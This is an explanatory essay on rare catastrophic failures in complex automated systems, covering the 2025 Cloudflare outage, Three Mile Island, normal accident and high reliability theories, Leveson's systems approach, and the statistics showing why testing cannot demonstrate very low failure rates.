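# Rare catastrophic failures in complex automated systems: the limits of quality control and the design of contingency plans

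## Rare catastrophic failures and the argument for planning for them

Automated systems route internet traffic, trade shares, balance power grids and, in the form of AI agents, write and run software with little supervision. Their makers test and review them, and they usually work. But occasionally one fails suddenly and on a large scale, sometimes because of a fault that looks trivial afterwards. Engineers and sociologists have argued since at least the 1980s about whether better checking could prevent such failures altogether, or whether operators have to assume that some will still happen and prepare for them.

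An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, shows how this can happen. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published an account the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see information about tables they could already use. A query that relied on the old behaviour then began to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of the configuration file it builds for the module that distinguishes human visitors from bots. The software that handles traffic sets aside memory for at most 200 entries and normally uses about 60. The longer file exceeded the limit and the software crashed. Every machine in the network fetches a new copy of the file every few minutes, so the fault spread across the network.

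Core traffic was largely restored by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. Engineers were gradually updating the database cluster, so for a while each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had built it, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The team at first mistook this pattern for an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, happened to go down too. This misdiagnosis caused part of the delay.

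### Terms

*Quality control* means everything people do to find or prevent faults before and during use: testing, review, certification, mathematical proof and backup components. The 200-entry limit was itself a precaution, meant to stop a module from using up memory. A *catastrophic failure* causes damage that far exceeds the operator's ordinary losses and that nobody can quickly undo. The Cloudflare outage was large but not catastrophic by this definition, because engineers had everything running again the same day.

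Two further terms come from *Normal Accidents* (1999; first published in 1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, as when a database permission leads to an error page on a stranger's website. It has *tight coupling* when its parts depend on each other so directly that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Both are matters of degree, and even in very complex systems most interactions are planned and visible.

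A *system accident*, or normal accident, comes from an unanticipated interaction of several failures, though *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies systems safety engineering to AI, points out that accidents can also happen when no single component has failed. The Cloudflare outage came close to this, because the database returned accurate information, the memory limit held, and the distribution system delivered the file promptly.

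*Common-cause failure* is the failure of several components for one shared reason. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, notes in its definition that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) gives the textbook example of two components that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, the chance is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience and risk studies that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in nuclear plants.

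*Containment* is design that limits how much damage a failure can do, whatever caused it. A *kill switch* lets a person or an automatic trigger stop a running system quickly. Stopping helps only if the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no further harm once stopped. A lift halted between floors is more or less in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight with its engines off is not. Finding a safe state can be difficult in software. An older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, still in use for some customers, did not crash on the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules against bots would therefore have turned away large numbers of genuine visitors.

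### The argument

The case for expecting failures and planning for them goes roughly like this:

1. Some interactions between parts never come up in testing. A system with 50 on/off settings has more than a thousand trillion combinations of them, before anyone considers timing, load or what other companies' systems are doing.
2. Where coupling is tight, people have no time to correct a bad interaction before it spreads. At Cloudflare an automated test picked up the trouble three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic, and engineers stopped the bad file from spreading almost three hours later.
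3. Nobody can show in advance that a failure rate is very low. By Downer's figure, a test unit would have to run for over 114,000 years without failing to demonstrate the billion hours between failures that critical subsystems commonly have to meet.
4. Exposure, the total amount of use summed over all copies of a system and all the time they run, is large. Aircraft of the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights when Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, took them as an example.
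5. Operators should therefore expect that some catastrophic failure will happen, and should decide beforehand how to stop it and limit the damage.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises strictly allow. If nobody can show that a failure rate is low, the operator has no grounds for treating the risk as negligible, but the rate is not necessarily high. The number of untested interactions and the tightness of the coupling also have to be established for each system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI, arguing that Perrow's ideas offer a basis for examining how organisations fail, but that applying them to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions within it.

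Despite these doubts, planning is still justified, because a failure need not be certain or even likely to be worth planning for. Suppose that a failure would cost $500 million, that it has a 5% chance of happening over the life of the system, and that a contingency plan would halve the loss. The plan then saves $12.5 million on average, so the operator should adopt it if it costs less than that. The operator does need some idea of the probability, which depends as much on exposure as on the failure rate.

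### From a low rate to a likely failure

Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* defines the failure rate of a repairable system, in effect, as the number which, multiplied by a short stretch of time, gives the expected number of failures in that stretch. If the rate is constant and failures are independent of one another, the number of failures over a longer period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events, and its mean is the rate multiplied by the time. NIST, the US standards agency, gives this as the simplest useful model for repairable equipment. The time can be a total over many copies: in a chapter on reliability testing the US National Academies apply the same formula to the summed running time of all the units on test. The Poisson probability of no failures at all is exp(−rate × exposure), so

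P(at least one failure) = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure).

If a system fails catastrophically once in a million system-days on average, a single copy would run for about 2,700 years between failures, but an operator with 1,000 copies should expect a failure about every 2.7 years.

| Copies | Years in use | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00365 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.365 | 31% |
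| 1,000 | 10 | 3.65 | 97% |

The operator would need a failure rate about 360 times lower to cut the whole fleet's ten-year figure from 97% to 1%.

The assumption of independence matters here. If the 1,000 copies instead ran identical software and only ever failed together, each at the same rate as before, the expected number of failed copies over ten years would still be 3.65. The chance of any failure would drop to 0.4%, but a failure would affect all 1,000 copies at once. The average loss would be the same only if a thousand simultaneous failures cost no more than a thousand separate ones, which is doubtful. Even an operator who could absorb single failures might not survive a simultaneous failure of all the copies.

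### When "eventually" does not follow

Anything with a non-zero chance of failing will eventually fail if that chance stays constant, since the expected number of failures grows without limit. People have long made the same argument about nuclear war. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recalls that in 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called such a war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The essay objects that the risk is not the same every year, because what happens in one year changes the odds in the next. The danger was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so high in 1962.

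If the rate changes over time, the Poisson formula still works, with the total expected number of failures in place of rate × exposure. Eventual failure is certain only if that total grows without limit. Suppose an operator expects 0.1 catastrophic failures in the first year and halves that number every year after. The sum 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … never exceeds 0.2, however long the system runs, and the chance of its ever failing is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom the essay quotes, did a similar sum for nuclear war, in which a 1% chance this year, cut each year to 80% of the year before, adds up to 5% for all time.

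Failure is eventually certain unless the failure rate falls fast enough. If the expected number of failures is 0.1 in the first year, then a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on, the total grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 years to reach one expected failure. In practice, it matters more that the yearly figure also depends on the number of copies in use. If an operator halves the failure rate per copy each year but doubles the number of copies, the expected number of failures stays at 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 63%. Garwin's sum also depends on the improvement continuing every year, forever, which nobody can promise.

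Software offers another way out, because it does not wear out. Either it contains a fault that can cause a catastrophe or it does not. Rushby and colleagues write the chance of getting through *n* uses without failure as

P(no failure in *n* uses) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the probability that the software has no such fault and *q* is the chance of failure per use if it does have one. The second term shrinks towards zero as use accumulates. The first does not shrink at all. With *p* at 90% and *q* at one in a million, the chance of surviving 100,000 flights is about 99%; for 62 million flights it is 90%, and there it stays. A constant-rate model with the same *q* would have put it at practically nothing.

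How reassuring this is depends on the basis for *p*, which is a judgement about how well the developers worked. That judgement holds only for the software assessed, in the conditions it was assessed for, so it is poorly suited to a network that takes in a new configuration file every few minutes.

### Unprovable, inevitable, pointless

Discussions of rare failures often conflate three claims: that nobody can prove a system free of catastrophic faults, that failure is inevitable, and that quality control is therefore pointless.

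The claim about proof is broadly right for complex systems. A mathematical proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or may leave out the situation that matters. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) argue in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that we cannot be certain a product has no faults, even when it has none. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers can comply fully with their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. They draw on the *Challenger* launch, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Because all three ended in disaster, these cases can show that such processes don't guarantee safety, but not how often they fail.

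It does not follow that failure is inevitable, which is a much stronger claim, because a product can be free of faults even if no one can know that it is. Perrow did call accidents inevitable, or "normal", in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling, but he meant this as a property of the system and "not a statement of frequency". He also counted few accidents as normal. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) denies that Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents and attributes them to preventable management failures. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find even Perrow's narrower claim "overly pessimistic", because engineers can often remove hazards or loosen the coupling.

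Even if failure were inevitable, quality control would still be worthwhile, because it matters how often failures happen. In the example of the 1,000 systems, cutting the failure rate tenfold reduces the ten-year chance of a catastrophe from 97% to 31%, and cutting it a hundredfold reduces it to under 4%. Aviation has cut its accident rate by even more. According to an LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, the 1929 rate of roughly one fatal crash per million miles flown would today mean over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Downer doubts that tests and calculations could ever establish such reliability beforehand, but he accepts that jetliners have it. He attributes this to long service experience with designs that change little, and warns that nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to become as reliable in the same way. AI agents are numerous, but their designs change a great deal.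 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nevertheless predicts that testing, staged deployment and layered defences will significantly reduce AI accidents if developers implement them properly.

Quality control mostly makes failures rarer. Containment limits the damage when they happen, and it can work without a complete list of causes. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. After the outage, Cloudflare committed to improving both quality control and containment by checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input and by adding more kill switches.

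## Theories of why accidents happen in complex organisations

Perrow's idea of the normal accident began with a single case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident, then an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and then the 1984 book. Researchers who had studied organisations with unusually good safety records disagreed with him, and engineers have since criticised both sides. The dispute matters for contingency planning because it is partly about how far anyone can rely on prevention.

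### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* leaves open whether the first fault was mechanical or electrical. According to a *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course, which follows Perrow's account step by step, the fault was probably a false signal caused by a leak of perhaps a cup of water.

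A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, because the products of fission keep decaying. Within 13 seconds, three more things had gone wrong:

1. The emergency pumps started, but no water got through, because two valves had stayed closed since maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. They found the closed valves eight minutes later.
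2. A relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure. It should have closed after about ten seconds, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident*, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
3. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The operators therefore did not know that the reactor was losing water. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. They relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a surge tank connected to the vessel, which was high. When emergency pumps began to inject water, the operators cut back the flow, as they had learned in training, because a completely full pressuriser cannot absorb shocks in the pipes. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to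 vibrate. Both actions would have been sensible if the reactor had been full, but because it was losing water, they uncovered the core.

The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the coolant. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, that over half the core melted, and that all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. Little radioactivity escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

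Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, any of which the plant could easily have handled on its own. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the NRC issued the week after the accident, lists six potential human, design and mechanical failures, while the American Nuclear Society names poor instruments and poor emergency training as root causes. A light showing the valve's true position would probably have been enough to prevent the meltdown. Perrow could accept all this because his claim is about the next combination of faults that nobody has thought of yet. But he also says that people at the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed by the possibility that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, and the events at Three Mile Island cannot show that.

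### Complexity, coupling and control

Perrow generalised from the plant to two properties of systems, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions tend to be complex where parts sit close together, share components, feed back on one another or can be observed only indirectly. For example, a chemical plant links two stages when it uses waste heat from one to warm the other. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Coupling is tight where steps cannot wait or change order, where only one method works, and where the only slack is what the designers built in. It is looser in a university, which can find a substitute for an absent teacher, than in a nuclear reactor, where nothing can replace the water that cools a hot core.

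| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, government agencies with several goals |

System accidents happen mainly in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. A dam can also fail disastrously, but the cause is a part giving way, and people can understand what has happened even if they can't stop it.

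Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because failures spread quickly and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But complex systems also need local discretion, because only the people close to the equipment are likely to understand an unusual combination of small faults. Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for one organisation to have both, and he saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. At Three Mile Island, the operators made things worse by giving the standard response, which central control is supposed to ensure.

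Accidents that are normal in Perrow's sense can still be rare, just as death is normal but happens to each person only once. Catastrophes are rarer still because they also require unfavourable surroundings. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because other conditions, such as an unfavourable wind or an unwarned population nearby, were missing. Perrow also compares the Vaiont dam disaster in Italy, where about 3,000 people died without warning, with the Teton dam disaster in the United States, where people had a few hours' warning and only a few died. Planners can arrange for people to be warned and kept at a distance without knowing what will cause the accident.

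Perrow recommended either abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, scaling them back or redesigning them with simpler interactions and looser coupling.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts started from the observation that some organisations do hazardous work under time pressure for years with very few serious accidents. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme of the activities they had looked at. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers found it surprisingly flexible in daily work. Even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing, and at least three people check the setting of the gear that stops the aircraft on deck.

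This line of work, which came to be called high reliability theory, offers a solution to Perrow's dilemma. Training and a shared culture provide the centralisation, so people who act on their own still act consistently. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and colleagues later described the habits of mind involved, including a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify, and deference to whoever has the most experience with the problem, whatever their rank.

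The evidence on what makes organisations highly reliable is weaker than it looks. Roberts proposed that an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation still in operation would meet this definition, since one can imagine it failing at every second of the day. Researchers in the field also chose organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from within the field, concedes that the units studied were not necessarily representative even of their own organisations.

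Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that air traffic control and aircraft carriers were not the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and it keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues saw more complexity in the carriers, writing that nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely. These descriptions may both be accurate, because an operation can have more tasks than anyone can know without those tasks interacting in surprising ways. But if the carriers were loosely coupled, their record is poor evidence that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

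The seaman's right to abort a landing is also a special case, because breaking off a landing at sea almost always puts the aircraft in a safe state. The seaman therefore doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues still want pilots to be able to abort landings, but they point out that someone has to arrange the runways and procedures so that stopping one danger does not create another. Any emergency stop that staff can use on their own judgement needs the same planning.

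### Nuclear near-misses and backups that backfire

In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near-misses in the US nuclear weapons system. As Perrow summarises it, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew lessons that made matters worse, because safety competed with the interests of groups within them. Sagan added organisational politics to Perrow's mostly structural explanation.

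In 1979, US missile-warning computers wrongly reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, attributes the false alert to coincidences that would have been hard to predict, including the loading of data from a training tape just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed.

It is debatable how much near-misses prove. Leveson and colleagues remark that Sagan's collection of near-misses could equally be read as a record of luck or of robust defences, since no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over 60 years. Deciding between these readings would require knowing how many other safeguards still stood between each incident and a disaster, and how likely they were to fail for the same reason.

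Sagan also argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good, because each is a new part that can fail in new ways. Such a failure can cause an accident, whereas common-cause failure, whose effect experimenters have measured, only makes a backup less useful. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

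Backups can change people's behaviour as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber O-rings to seal each joint in its booster rockets. The second ring helped persuade decision-makers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather even if the first ring failed. When the first ring did fail, it led to the failure of the second.

Operators still have reason to use backups. Leveson and colleagues accept that backups reduce accidents from random component failures in loosely coupled systems. Backups are much less useful against design errors, since a second copy of a badly designed part has the same flaw.

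### Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both camps wrongly assume that accidents start with something failing, and so they either look for ways to make parts and people more reliable or despair of doing so. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and a system can have either property without the other.

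Reliability and safety are different properties, so a system can fail even when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a burst of sensor noise, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. More reliable legs, software or engines would not have prevented the crash. Reactors of the Chernobyl design were not safe either, although their calculated mean time between failures is 10,000 years. The same distinction applies to people. The operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in that they followed their training, while someone who prevents an accident by breaking a rule is unreliable but safe.

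Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Dulac and colleagues set it out in 2011 under the name STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes). Roughly, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. State the constraints that the system must never violate. For the lander, the engines must stay on until the craft reaches the surface.
2. Work out who or what enforces each constraint, from the software up through managers to regulators, and how they would find out that it no longer holds.
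3. Check whether each controller, human or automatic, has an accurate picture of the state of the system.

At Three Mile Island, the third step would have drawn attention to a light that showed whether the valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had closed. The second step explains the contamination of drinking water at Walkerton, Canada, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that took over had no duty to report contamination to the ministries responsible. Officials therefore stopped hearing when the water violated a quality constraint and could no longer enforce it.

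Controls also weaken over time. Dulac and colleagues modelled the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* as a feedback loop in which launch pressure and budget cuts reduced safety work. Because accidents usually take a while to follow, the reductions seemed harmless and led to further reductions. One remedy they propose is to have an outside body enforce safety standards, so that deadlines and budgets can't weaken them.

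Leveson's criticism of Perrow is partly unfair. Dulac and colleagues say that redundancy was the only engineering solution he considered, but he also recommended simpler and looser designs, and he credited air traffic control with loosening its coupling. The real disagreement is about whether organisations will accept the loss of efficiency from such designs. Perrow doubted that they would for the most dangerous systems, because the people who profit from them do not bear all the harm from accidents. Leveson's group treats it as a trade-off that society has to decide, with information from engineers.

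STAMP depends on someone thinking of the right constraint. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always find a constraint that nobody enforced, so it is hard to imagine an accident that would count against STAMP. It is better understood as a method for finding hazards than as a prediction about where accidents will happen.

### Whether Perrow's theory can be tested

Leveson and colleagues make a similar complaint about Perrow, observing that accident rates do not follow his chart. Airliners have very few accidents, while mining, which he places much lower on the chart, has always been dangerous. The complaint is not decisive, because the theory covers only system accidents, and Perrow attributes most mining accidents to ordinary component failures. But that defence works only if investigators can tell the two kinds of accident apart without knowing what the theory predicts.

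Perrow does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, although MIT Technology Review's "Normal Accidents" (2000) declared that all four had borne out his warnings perfectly. In a footnote to his book of the same name, which Leveson and colleagues quote, he also admits that he may have judged how tightly coupled a system was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

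Researchers can avoid this by measuring complexity and coupling from the designs before looking at the accident records. Perrow cites work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that took roughly this approach to petrochemical plants and supported the theory, but it covers only one industry.

The sociologist John Downer gives a different argument that some accidents are unavoidable. Engineers have to rely on beliefs about materials, loads and wear that they can never test completely, and some of these beliefs will be wrong even though there were good reasons to hold them. He calls the resulting failures epistemic accidents. His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had expected any crack in the aircraft's skin to grow slowly or open in a controlled way, but many small cracks joined up, causing the accident without an unlikely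 coincidence of separate failures.

Downer's argument adds a second source of unavoidable accidents, with consequences that researchers could check, although it does not make Perrow's chart any less circular. Epistemic accidents should be more common in novel designs. The same accident can happen again to any copy of the design until engineers correct their mistake, after which such accidents should become rarer. Engineers learn less from a normal accident, because the same coincidence is unlikely to recur. However, investigators have to judge after the event which mistaken beliefs were reasonable.

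### Software and AI

Perrow at first thought that software might cause normal accidents on a world scale. The year 2000 tested this idea, because many older programs could not handle the new date. Many failures occurred, but they stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had believed, although extensive repairs beforehand had also helped.

Williams and Yampolskiy applied both sociological theories to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). They expect that as AI components take on a wider role in a system, operators will find the system harder to understand and it will have more normal accidents. Tools that explain an AI system's errors may help, but they also add parts that can mislead operators, much as two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.

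Shrivastava and colleagues propose reconciling normal accident theory and high reliability theory by considering time. In their account, an organisation starts out careful, but its good record makes it complacent. Daily practice drifts away from written procedure, which does no harm until an emergency requires close coordination that people can no longer provide. High reliability theory would then describe the early years, and normal accident theory the eventual accident. This is plausible, but it makes both theories harder to refute, since any accident can be taken as proof that the organisation had already stopped being highly reliable.

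Ding argues that both theories start too late, when the software is already in use. He examined three military accidents and one success, and found that developers had often settled the design years earlier with little input from the people who would use it. During the 2003 Iraq war, the US Patriot air defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, a quarter of its 12 engagements. One of these incidents fits Perrow's theory well, because radars working close together had generated tracks of missiles that did not exist. But training exercises had already shown that the system had difficulty telling friend from foe, and nobody had fixed the problem.

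The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with a tanker, which killed ten sailors, does not fit easily with high reliability theory, whose proponents regard the freedom to depart from procedure as a source of safety. The captain had got used to running the steering system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. This departure removed built-in safeguards and increased the danger.

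For contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when Air Force programmers worked with users to repair an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. The argument for involving users early is reasonable, but it rests on four cases that Ding selected, and the only success among them lasted 17 days.

*Unsafe at any AUC* argues more generally that the hazards behind famous disasters were usually well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. For example, an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later rising rates set off the run that destroyed it.

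Hindsight may explain some of this pattern. Perrow warns that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident and never visit the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Most large organisations probably have warnings on file that were not followed by an accident. Hindsight is a weaker explanation when a bank changes its model after an unwelcome result, because the bank has clearly noticed the warning.

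As a remedy, *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends a practice that large internet companies already use. Managers agree in advance how unreliable a service may be, and if it exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually still overrule them, but doing so is deliberately made hard. Most importantly, managers commit themselves before they know which product will be late.

### What the theories predict

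| Theory | Accidents should be more common where | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Interactions are complex and coupling is tight | Systems classed this way in advance have no more system accidents than others |
| High reliability | Training, vigilance and local discretion are weak | Operators with the same equipment and different habits do equally well |
| Leveson's systems approach | Constraints or feedback are missing, even if all parts work | Enforcing more of the right constraints does not reduce losses |
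| Epistemic accidents | Designs are new or change quickly | New designs fail no more often than old ones |
| Ding's account of software | Users have little say until late in development | Early involvement of users makes no difference to accidents |

A single accident rarely shows which of these theories is right. The Cloudflare outage, for example, fits at least four of them. Perrow would point to a network that sent a new file to every machine within minutes. A high reliability theorist would point to a team that mistook the fault for an attack. Leveson would ask why nothing stopped the database from sending out a file that was too long for the software that had to read it. The outage also resembles Downer's epistemic accidents, because the query relied on an assumption about the database that had been true until that morning.

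More informative evidence would come from comparing operators who run the same equipment with different training, or one company before and after it loosens the coupling and changes nothing else. Air traffic control comes closest to the second comparison. Perrow and Leveson, who agree on little else, both credit its safety to looser coupling, but its technology also stayed much the same for decades, which would make it safer according to Downer's argument.

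## Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

The people who run a system need to know how often to expect accidents. Running the system for a while and counting the failures works well for failures that happen every few weeks, but badly for those that should happen less than once in a thousand years. The reason is simple arithmetic and does not depend on any theory of organisations.

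### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. By the exposure formula, it gets through *t* hours without failing with probability exp(−*rt*). Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* need a test so long that a system with rate *r* would pass it only 5% of the time:

exp(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *t* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

To show with 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is below *r* per hour, testers must run it for 4.6/*r* hours without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4.7/*r* hours in total for 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the failure-free test times for both confidence levels.

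| Rate to demonstrate (95% confidence) | Failure-free time, one copy | Failure-free time, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 342,000 years | 342 years |
| 1 in a trillion hours | 342 million years | 342,000 years |

Downer's figure of 114,000 years is a billion hours. A system that fails on average once in a billion hours has a 37% chance of passing a test of that length, so 95% confidence requires a test three times as long.

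Such demanding requirements have a practical basis. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. They also mention a processor for urban trains that had to meet a rate of one failure in a trillion hours.

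An operator who wants 95% confidence that a system has at most a 1% chance of failing during a planned period of use needs a failure-free test 300 times as long as that period. Most systems cannot be tested for that long before release, so testing cannot demonstrate this level of safety beforehand.

A system that passes its tests may have a very low failure rate, but passing does not establish that. Suppose one system fails on average once in 10,000 hours and another once in a billion. The first has about a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test, and the second is almost certain to pass. A pass alone therefore gives testers little reason to think they have the second system rather than the first.

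### Testing, fixing and extrapolating

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered whether engineers could avoid such long tests. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for over a million years on average before it failed. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow anyone to test more than ten copies.

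A reliability growth model is one possible shortcut. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and record how long each version lasts. The model fits a curve to these times to estimate the failure rate of the latest version, which nobody has yet tested for long.

Butler and Finelli applied a model of this kind to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the chance of failure to about a quarter of its previous value, so the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But testers can fix a fault only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to cause one. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault to cause a failure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

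Even these figures assume that progress continues at the same pace. Littlewood and Strigini explain that it usually slows down because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, so more testing is needed to rule that out.

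Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They warn that this estimate is optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. Accelerated testing doesn't help with flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it suits an emergency shutdown system that has to act only occasionally much better.

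### Starting from a belief

A confidence level of 95% means that a bad system would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a system which has passed is good also depends on what people had reason to believe about it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

They start with an observer who finds every failure rate λ equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density *t*₀exp(−λ*t*₀), which makes high rates implausible. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours is the average of exp(−λ*t*) over that density:

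P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = ∫ exp(−λ*t*) *t*₀exp(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After *t*₀ hours without failure, the observer should give the system a 50% chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the observer should give it a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, 50% for the next thousand, and 0.1% for the next million.

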